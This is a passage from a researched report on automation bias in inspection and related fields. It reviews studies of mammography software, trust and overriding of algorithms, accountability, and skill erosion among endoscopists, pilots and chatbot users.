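Experienced professionals can be affected as well. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied British professionals who read breast X-rays and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. The software marked places that might show cancer, averaging about two marks per case. Most marks were therefore false, much like the flags on a circuit-board line.

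Twenty readers examined 60 cases with the software's marks beside them. Thirty were cancers, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many that the software got wrong. It had marked ten correctly, marked only the wrong places in eleven, and left nine unmarked. The readers recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers recruited another 19 readers to examine the same cases without the software. The percentages of correct decisions were:

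| Cancers | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six senior readers then reviewed the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. With those six cancers excluded, readers with the software made the correct decision on 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it did so on 54%.

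The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they had not planned the second group when they tested the first. The readers with the software also did somewhat worse on the correctly marked cancers, where it should have helped them. That difference was not statistically significant, but it could mean that they were already weaker readers. But 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, and the gap between the groups was much larger for the unmarked cancers. The software probably accounts for a good part of that larger gap.

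Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways missing marks could mislead a reader. The reader might pay less attention to an unmarked case and stop searching too soon. Or the reader might see something suspicious, notice that the software had not marked it, and decide that it was harmless. In the second case, the reader would be using the software to judge what they had found, though its makers intended it only to help readers find things.

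A rough calculation shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. If readers skipped about four in ten of the unmarked cases, their correct recalls of visible cancers would fall from 54% to 33%, and their mistaken recalls of normal cases from 12% to about 7%. If they instead looked at every case but wanted more evidence before recalling anyone, a standard signal detection model predicts that mistaken recalls would fall to about 4%. The actual figure was 6%, so readers may have been doing both. A plant would need to know which its inspectors were doing, because telling them to search longer will not help those who have already seen a defect and dismissed it.

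Some readers did not notice how badly the software was performing. Only ten of the 20 answered a questionnaire afterwards, but five of those said its marks were more useful than in an earlier trial because fewer were distracting. In the weld experiment, by contrast, most people noticed an error early on. Anyone can detect a wrong size by measuring it, but when the software fails to mark a cancer and the reader also sees nothing, the case looks like a correct result.

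That earlier trial, in which 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without the software, found no overall benefit or harm. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* reports that later analysis found the software both helped and harmed, depending on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case. An algorithm in a factory could have similarly mixed effects even if a trial found the same number of escaped defects before and after its introduction.

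### When almost everything is sound

When an algorithm works well, defects are very rare among the parts it passes. On the invented line, 1.4 of the 952 passed parts are defective, or about one in 680. Since people tend to miss rare targets, an inspector double-checking the passed parts would probably miss many of the defects, even if they didn't trust the algorithm at all.

*Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes this problem in repeated inspections as the "fault rate effect", in which people detect a smaller share of defects at each successive stage. The trade publication I-Connect007 cites handbook figures that one full visual inspection is about 87% effective and three are 99.7% effective. The 99.7% figure seems to assume that the later inspectors do as well as the first, because three independent inspections that each missed 13% of defects would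 together miss about 0.2%. But the same publication says that inspection gets less effective as defect rates fall.

It is easy to make the same mistake with an algorithm by assuming that inspectors will miss their usual share of the defects it leaves behind. If the algorithm misses 7% of defects and inspectors miss their usual 25% of those, fewer than 2% escape. But if inspectors miss 60% of the few defects that remain, more than 4% escape. The remaining defects may also be harder to see. The mammography readers who worked without the software's marks recalled 90% of the cancers it marked correctly but only 46% of those it left unmarked, so people and software tended to miss the same cancers.

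Inspectors may not fully adapt to a new defect rate either. *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* reports an experiment in which ten people accepted or rejected computer-drawn chips while the researchers varied the defect rate and the payoffs. The model that best fitted their choices allowed for "sluggish beta", people's tendency to adjust their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. An inspector who moves from a pile with many defects to one with very few would therefore probably reject parts less readily than before, but still more readily than the new rate alone would justify.

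Rarity cannot fully explain the mammography result, because both groups read the same cases. Readers' expectations might explain some of it. In the earlier trial, a set of cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and between six and eleven unmarked normal cases, so readers who had taken part had good reason to think that an unmarked case was probably normal. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that the software would miss so many. Those readers may have been relying on a reasonable lesson from the earlier trial that no longer applied, rather than trusting the software blindly.

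### Newer systems

Few experiments have studied factory inspectors using current AI, and the Siemens experiment mainly compared ways to display the algorithm's assessment. The closest recent work is on other kinds of inspection. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games with the help of a model that described and judged each image. They did much better with the model when defects were subtle or hard to see, but their accuracy fell when its description or judgement was wrong. When the model described the image correctly but judged it wrongly, even the most accurate group, which could also consult written information about defects, was right only 54.6% of the time.

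*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports similarly mixed results among specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Specialists working with the AI usually did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual awakenings. Those who used a transparent version to check the results often did better than the AI alone on the total counts that matter to doctors. The degree to which individuals followed the AI ranged from about 10% to 78% on the paper's measure, and one scorer accepted false detections and corrected too little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

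Manufacturers are building systems that rely on people to catch the algorithm's errors. In 2026, Sandia National Laboratories' *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* described a new process for checking ceramic parts for nuclear weapons. Operators now search for tiny defects through microscopes, which takes one to two years to learn. In the new process, AI highlights possible defects on a screen. Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer in charge, said that "if there's a defect AI misses, the operator will catch it".

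According to R&D World, the system shows the original images beside the AI's markings and lists the most likely defects first, so operators can deal with the obvious problems quickly. But a defect the AI scored low will appear near the end of the list, after a long run of sound parts, with nothing on the screen to point it out.

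## What makes people more or less willing to override over time?

An inspector who notices that the algorithm is wrong must still decide to overrule it. People's willingness to do so depends on their experience with the aid, who is watching, and how overriding it would affect them. A high override rate is neither good nor bad in itself.

Inspectors' overrides also need to be right more often than random clearing would be. On the invented line, about 61% of flagged parts are sound, so an inspector who cleared flagged parts at random would be right about 61% of the time. On a circuit-board line where 99 of every 100 flagged joints are sound, random clearing would be right 99% of the time. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang made this kind of comparison for judges who set bail with an algorithm's advice. 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode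 the algorithm than it would have done, and most did no better than chance.

### How trust changes with experience

*Measurement of human trust in a hybrid inspection system* (Jiang, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2004), from the group behind the circuit-board simulator, found that people's trust depends on whether a system makes false alarms or misses. *Measurement of trust over time in hybrid inspection systems* (Master, Jiang and colleagues, 2005), from the same group, then followed trust over three blocks of trials. A conservative system tends to miss defects, a risky one raises more false alarms, and a neutral one leans neither way.

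Both studies also looked at which of four beliefs best predicted a person's overall trust. Competence is the belief that the system does its job well, predictability that one can tell what it will do, and reliability that it works consistently. Faith is the belief that it will cope with situations it has not met yet. Master and colleagues found this pattern:

| System | Overall trust between stages | What predicted trust |
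|---|---|---|
| Conservative (more misses) | Changed significantly | Faith in all three blocks, predictability in the second and third |
| Risky (more false alarms) | Changed significantly | Faith in all three blocks, and competence |
| Neutral | No significant change | Reliability |

Predictability may have mattered only later with the conservative system because people needed time to learn what it tended to miss. An inspector who knows that an algorithm misses cracks near bolt holes can override it there and trust it elsewhere. Inspectors on a screening line, who never see the missed defects, would struggle to learn where the algorithm fails. Both papers suggest using trust ratings to predict which tasks people will hand to the machine. That would help a plant forecast how often inspectors will override the algorithm, but not how good those decisions will be.

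People with years of experience on the same system can still differ widely in how readily they override it. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British rail signallers, all with at least five years' experience of software that sets routes for trains. A signaller can leave the software alone or step in and set a route before it does. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, at the same time of day.

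The signallers spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening, and they differed even when they worked at the same workstation with almost identical traffic. One signaller intervened much more on one day than on another, although the workstation was reportedly running smoothly on both days. A single shift is therefore a poor basis for judging whether someone overrides often.

People who intervened less were more likely to say that they trusted the software and understood how it worked. This comparison involved only 13 people, and it is unclear whether understanding the software made them comfortable leaving it alone or leaving it alone made them feel that they understood it. The paper classes every intervention as disuse, but it did not measure whether the trains ran better or worse as a result, so some interventions may have been good decisions.

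### Who is watching

People may also override an aid because they do not want others to see them relying on it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers for what looked like an ordinary job sorting images. Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bird or truck. After the worker chose a category for a picture, the AI gave its answer, and the worker could switch to it if the two differed. The instructions correctly stated that the AI was right 85% of the time, a higher rate than any worker achieved alone.

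A human resources specialist scored the workers, and those with higher scores had a better chance of repeating the job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the job with the same AI.

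| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the two disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The workers whose reliance on the AI was visible overrode it more often and did worse as a result. Their additional overrides were about as good as random ones. Almog simulated what would have happened if the other group had rejected a random 14% of the AI answers they accepted. That group's average gain from using the AI would have fallen from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the watched workers gained.

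Successful collaborators are workers who did better with the AI than the AI did alone. Almog estimates from the last row of the table that visibility reduced their share by a quarter. This estimate is less certain than the overall fall in accuracy because it compares about 37 of 150 workers with about 55 of 299, and a gap of that size could fairly easily arise by chance.

Workers seem to have worried about looking unsure. After the task, they could choose one strength for their public feedback to mention. Among workers whose feedback would not reveal how much they had used the AI, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% of those whose feedback would reveal it. The instructions had just reminded the second group that heavy reliance might concern future employers, which may have exaggerated the difference. Telling some workers that the specialist already knew about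 their good track record made no difference to how much they relied on the AI.

Their worry had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to score one another, and paid them partly according to how accurate their eventual partner was. The workers took off about as many points for three extra switches to the AI's answer as for one wrong answer. This penalty may be partly sensible, because someone who reaches the same accuracy with fewer switches probably gave better initial answers.

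A simple model in the paper shows how such a penalty distorts decisions. Let κ be the chance that the AI is right and p the worker's confidence in their own answer. To maximise accuracy, the worker should switch to the AI's answer whenever p is below κ. If the worker expects a penalty for each switch equivalent to losing λ in accuracy, the cut-off drops to κ − λ. The returning workers put 0.36 times as much weight on reliance as on accuracy. With λ at 0.36 and κ at 0.85, a worker would switch only when less than 49% sure, so someone who was 60% sure would keep an answer that was less likely to be right than the AI's.

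The opposite can happen if supervisors reward reliance on the AI. The cut-off then rises above κ, and workers give up answers that were more likely to be right than the AI's. A factory could easily create this pressure by tracking each inspector's overrides. In 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was testing software to assign warehouse staff and that some managers kept bypassing it. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), internal documents described closer tracking of manual changes and a plan to enforce the software's decisions. Amazon called the story's premise incorrect and said it was testing the tools at a few American warehouses, where managers still made the final staffing decisions.

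Almog's result applies best to inspectors who, like the freelancers, are less accurate than the algorithm. If an experienced inspector judges certain parts better than the algorithm does, relying on it less could do no harm or even help. Almog also expects the effect to be stronger in ordinary workplaces, where employers judge people on more than their accuracy at one task.

### When overriding pays

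People can improve on an algorithm when they have information it lacks. One Amazon manager, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, asked whether the software took into account that a tall, heavy worker was far better at one physical job than an older, smaller colleague. It is hard to know how often such overrides help, because nobody sees how the original plan would have worked. Inspection has the same problem, since nobody learns whether a scrapped part was sound unless someone tests it.

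Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But merchants did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, and worse for mature and declining ones. Merchants may know things about newer products that the tool's data doesn't yet include. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern at another large retailer. According to its summary of the field data, managers improved forecasts when there was little past data or much uncertainty, but could make them worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

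If inspection works the same way, overrides should be most useful soon after a plant launches a new part or changes a material, and least useful on a part it has made for years. A plant that sets the same override target for every product would discourage overrides where they help most. A product's age is only a rough guide, though, because a new supplier or a worn tool can produce an unfamiliar defect in an old part.

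A lower rate of overriding may also mean that the advice has improved. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm told packers which box to use and in what order to put items into it. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower overall. According to Sun and colleagues, packers sometimes knew a better solution than the algorithm's, and sometimes were unable or unwilling to follow its instructions exactly. An arrangement that works in the algorithm's calculations may be very difficult to pack by hand.

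They then built an algorithm that predicted when packers were likely to switch to a larger box and adjusted the instructions in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the packages the new one targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The improvement came from using the packers' behaviour to adjust the instructions. An inspector who keeps overriding the same type of flag may likewise have found a weakness in the algorithm, and ordering that inspector to comply would hide it.

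Old habits are another reason for overriding. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommended how far to reduce prices. A pilot had raised revenue by almost 6%, but when Zara introduced the software more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. They still followed an older rule of thumb based on how soon stock would run out, although the goal was to maximise revenue. The longer the stock was likely to last, the more often they rejected the software's price.

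Showing Zara managers the expected revenue did not significantly change how often they accepted recommendations. When Zara added a reference point to help them interpret the figure, the acceptance rate among managers of franchised stores rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. Inspectors may also rely on habits, such as rejecting any visible scratch because an earlier customer complained about scratches. They will probably learn little from a defect score of 62 unless they know what happened to other parts with that score.

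### Room to adjust the answer

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it would do better than the person. Almog mentions earlier research in which people overreacted to a single piece of bad advice. To make this less likely, Almog warned the freelancers that the AI might miss easy images. In the weld experiment, trainees who noticed an early error accepted fewer errors overall, though this comparison has the problems described earlier. Such caution is useful if the first error is typical of the algorithm, but if such errors are rare, it can lead people to reject good advice.

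Letting people adjust an algorithm's output can reduce their aversion to using it. In experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2018, cited by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, people forecast students' test scores and could choose to use a statistical model's forecasts. They were more willing to use the model's forecasts if they could adjust them slightly, and the size of the allowed adjustment mattered little.

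Letting operators make small changes to a recommendation suits machine settings well. If the algorithm recommends 182 degrees, an operator who can choose anything between 180 and 184 may be happier to use it, and the narrow range limits the damage from a bad adjustment. This is harder to apply to decisions about whether to accept or scrap a part, because there is nothing between the two, although an inspector could change the estimated size of a flaw or hold the part for another test. Small adjustments also can't fix advice that is badly wrong. If the right temperature is 170 degrees, the operator needs to reject the recommendation, but the freedom to move it by two degrees could make it feel like the operator's own choice.

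### Making people accountable

Holding people accountable for results can make them check an automated aid more carefully, but it doesn't always. In flight simulations by Skitka and colleagues, students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made fewer errors. When Mosier and colleagues made professional pilots accountable in a similar way, it had no effect, although pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors.

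The instruction probably made the students more careful because they started with little at stake. Professional pilots are used to answering for their decisions, so a researcher's announcement adds little. Inspectors who sign for every batch are probably more like the pilots, so reminding them of their responsibility may not change much.

A personnel-selection experiment gives another reason for doubt. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten job applicants for each of two posts, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each post, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and people could discover these errors only by opening more detailed pages.

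One group received basic instructions. A second was also warned that similar systems could make errors and told to check the ratings. A third read that the law required a human decision, that they were responsible for it, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. The warning about errors led to some additional checking. In the first task, the warned group opened about 15 of the most detailed pages about applicants' qualifications and personality, compared with about 8 in the basic group. The third group reported feeling more responsible but did not check significantly more than the basic group.

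Neither instruction significantly improved the choices. People in every group picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, so there was little room to do better. Across all participants, those who checked more tended to choose better, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The group warned about errors rated its own decisions more highly than the basic group did, even though its decisions were not significantly better. A plant that asked inspectors whether a warning had helped could get a misleadingly positive answer.

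The paper cites earlier research in which people performed better when they were held responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were held responsible only for its outcome. An inspector can control whether to measure a scratch but not whether a hidden crack later grows. Inspectors who are required to measure the scratch know what to do, whereas inspectors who are threatened with blame for a missed defect may just reject every doubtful part.

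### What an override costs the inspector

Overriding the algorithm can benefit the plant but not the inspector. Suppose that releasing a sound part which the algorithm flagged saves the plant €40, and that releasing a defective one costs it €400. On average, the plant gains from a release whenever the inspector is more than about 91% sure that the part is sound. But if a release requires a three-minute form and a signature, while scrapping the part requires neither, the inspector does the extra work and receives none of the €40. If the part later fails, the inspector's name is on the form. Even an inspector who is 98% sure that the part is sound might sensibly scrap it.

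Inspectors can be just as reluctant to override in the other direction. To reject a part that the algorithm scored 95 out of 100, an inspector may have to stop the line in front of colleagues who are waiting to meet a target. If the part is sound, everyone knows who caused the delay, whereas an inspector who accepts a part that later fails can blame the score. A written right to override does not change these incentives.

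Time pressure can also make people override the algorithm more. Where clearing a flag takes one keystroke but confirming a defect means using a microscope and filling in a repair record, a hurried inspector will be tempted to clear too many flags. At Zara, managers of company-owned stores overrode the software more often when they had more prices to set, perhaps because they fell back on their old rule of thumb, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow the software more. Before changing the line speed, a plant would need to know whether overriding or following the algorithm is quicker for its inspectors, and then have someone re-examine a sample of parts from both kinds of decision.

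## Does unaided skill decline after months or years with an aid?

To find out whether an aid erodes a skill, researchers need to test people's unaided performance before they start using the aid and again months or years later. They also need to test similar people who never had the aid. Suppose inspectors find 80% of the defects in a set of test parts, start working with an algorithm, and a year later find only 74% in a similar set without its help. If colleagues at a sister plant without the algorithm drop from 80% to 76% in the same year, perhaps because a new alloy makes cracks harder to see, the algorithm accounts for only two of the six points.

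No published study appears to test whether factory inspectors, NDT technicians or process operators lose unaided skill after months or years with an aid. Evidence from outside factories is also thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill retention in only one study, the contested colonoscopy study mentioned earlier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* mainly adds an older pattern from aviation.

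Cost is probably one reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 74% in the share of defects inspectors catch, a plant would need their verdicts on roughly 770 defective parts before introducing the algorithm and another 770 afterwards. On a line where 2% of parts are defective, that means examining about 38,000 ordinary parts each time, so the plant would have to build a test set with known defects.

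### Colonoscopy in Poland

Colonoscopy is the closest well-studied task to visual inspection in a factory. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel and searches the lining for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Like a factory inspector, the doctor seldom learns what they missed. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

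In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, it came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

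Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London, who called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The researchers more cautiously described it as hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about the study.

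That caution seems right, because the study follows the same doctors before and after but has no comparison group, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the four centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without the software, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patient characteristics cannot rule this out, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the unaided group.

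The doctors may also have worked faster. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist who reviewed the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that it did not report camera withdrawal times, which could greatly affect detection. Zhou also says it is unclear whether the later patients who had unaided examinations were chosen at random.

The examinations with the software switched on are hard to interpret too. Doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), compared with 28.4% without any help a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20%, which should have taken the rate to about 34%. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated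 the software's benefit because the doctors in them were already doing worse without it. Data from a fifth centre that did not use the software over the same winter would have helped to settle this.

The drop also varied widely between centres. It was 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two with the highest initial detection rates, and 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two. The researchers mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This might explain why the best centres dropped furthest, but not why all four dropped, because the weaker centres should have improved if chance had produced the differences between centres in the autumn.

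Most of the change came from a few people. The five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. There is no obvious reason why software would erode women's skill and not men's. It is more likely that something happened to a few doctors or at one centre, since even a small disturbance could produce this result in so small a group.

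Two other measures in the study, adenomas per examination and advanced adenomas per examination, are compatible with a real loss of skill, although neither declined significantly. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate, but the measure is noisier. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the confidence interval includes a drop of almost half. These figures weaken a common objection, made in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that the lack of a significant decline in either measure is difficult to square with a real loss of skill.

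If the software did cause the decline, the doctors may have been searching less thoroughly rather than losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for nearly 28 years. An experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. If that habit persisted when it was off, they would have found fewer adenomas until they went back to searching properly, but nobody tested whether they recovered.

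van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, offer a kinder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot growths might pay more attention to exposing the whole lining or to judging which growths matter. This is plausible, but the study did not measure either of those things. Better exposure should also have helped the doctors find more adenomas on the days without the software.

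### Three years in Japan

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, in which Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a single centre in Japan from January 2021 to December 2023. Half its examination rooms had detection software, and the centre divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics, leaving 2,356 examinations in each group. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

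The study tracked how well doctors did both with the software and without it. Only the unaided results can conflict with the Polish result, since people can do better with an aid while getting worse without it. The study used a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results are above or below an expected rate, which shows a lasting change as a bend in the line. In the unaided examinations, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived continued to improve, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

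The two studies therefore conflict, and they also differ on who is affected. In Poland the centres with the best detection rates lost the most, while in Japan the doctors who were best at detection gained. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the Japanese study, says that the Polish decline was largest among less experienced doctors. That would help reconcile the studies, but all the Polish doctors were very experienced, and years of experience did not significantly predict detection.

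Regression to the mean makes the Japanese improvement more convincing. Doctors with good past results usually look slightly worse later, and those with poor results slightly better, but the good detectors improved. The lack of change among the poor detectors is a little less reassuring than it looks, because some of them should have improved by chance.

This study also lacks a comparison group. All the doctors used the software, so better equipment or training could have raised detection over the three years and hidden some erosion of skill. Because the study looked for a trend over the whole three years, it might have missed a small drop in the first few months that later disappeared. The Polish study covers only those first few months. The research team also included developers of the software.

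In 2026 the journal *Endoscopy* published an exchange of letters about the Japanese data. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found more of the dangerous growths without the software than with it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the figures:

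| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) |

According to the reply, these numbers are small, growths of this size are easy to see without help, and the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. The percentages are also odd, because 79 out of 2,356 patients is 3.4%, not 4.6%. They fit much better as shares of all the growths found, about 2,400 with the software and 1,700 without. If so, much of the apparent difference arises because doctors using the software found many more small growths, which made the dangerous ones a smaller share of the total. High-grade adenomas were about equally common per patient in both groups. The gap in cancers remains, and chance alone would produce one that large about 4% of the time.

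Henry and East argue that the software harms performance while it is in use. If they are right, that is a reason for concern in itself, but it is not skill erosion.

The most important limitation for factories is that the doctors in both studies still did a lot of unaided searching. The Polish doctors had days without the software, and the Japanese doctors worked in rooms with and without it. An inspector on a screening line may go years without searching unaided. The Japanese result is encouraging for plants that mix aided and unaided work, but it provides little evidence about plants where inspectors always use the aid.

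People who have an aid also don't always rely on it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used detection software. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, those in mid-career treated the software as a second pair of eyes, and most of those late in their careers stopped using it because the false alarms distracted them. The Polish doctors were also mostly late in their careers. Their software came on whether they wanted it or not, but if they ignored it, it is unlikely to have eroded their skill. Inspectors probably differ in how much they rely on an aid in the same way, so a plant's average could hide a decline among newer staff.

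Newer staff are also the group we know least about. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that the software helped these doctors detect more adenomas while they used it. Its priority for future research is how they later perform without the software.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

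Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades, so they provide better evidence on long exposure. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft whose flight computer handles navigation.

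Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off. Even so, the group flew fairly well by hand. On the approach to the airport area, flying without the autopilot or its guidance display, they missed one of 48 course assignments, five of 48 altitudes and seven of 48 speeds. With the autopilot on, they missed no courses, one altitude and four speeds.

The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment. The errors came later, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

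The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such failures. The pilots evidently found it much easier to notice a problem than to work out what to do about it. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the others in the cockpit. All five who did not check strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

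Pilots reported thinking about unrelated matters 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and had more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them otherwise. The study had only 16 participants and did not experimentally vary their attention, so it is also possible that easily distracted pilots were always worse at navigating.

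The study tested each pilot on only one day, so it cannot measure decline. Keeping track of a complicated approach may be harder than holding a course, in which case the same pilots might have made many of these errors twenty years earlier. Most of them were also unfamiliar with the airport, and the copilot had instructions not to offer help.

An older experiment did start from a known skill level. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to a set standard, then tested them again after four months without any flying. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots still scanned instruments and handled the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, calculating mentally and recognising abnormal situations. The two studies found the same pattern by different methods, so it is probably real, although not flying at all is a harsher condition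 than flying with an autopilot.

Hand-flying skills can decline too. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite research by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. Casner and colleagues themselves describe some rustiness and stress that manual skills last only if people learned them thoroughly.

### Control rooms

The long-term effect of less manual control on operators' thinking is still largely unmeasured in industrial control rooms. These should offer the best evidence, since Bainbridge was thinking of chemical plant and power station operators when she warned about automation. Control-room researchers often mention deskilling as a risk, but they have mostly studied workload, trust and awareness during a shift.

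For now, evidence from pilots is probably the best guide to how process operators' unaided skill changes. Supervising a kiln with automatic temperature control is much the same kind of work as flying with a flight computer. The machine holds the settings, and the person is supposed to know where the process is heading and notice when a sensor is wrong. The comparison is weakest on response time, because a pilot has seconds or minutes to deal with a failed instrument, while a kiln operator may have an hour and be able to ask a colleague.

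### A quarter of an hour with a chatbot

Unaided performance can also drop very quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant that had the solution to each one and would give it on request. The control group never had an assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

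The results for the last three problems were:

| Task | People analysed | Correct (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Liu and colleagues recognise that the 17-point gap in their original fractions experiment is too large. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment and based exclusions on a test taken beforehand, the gap shrank to six points and the difference in skipping was no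 longer statistically significant.

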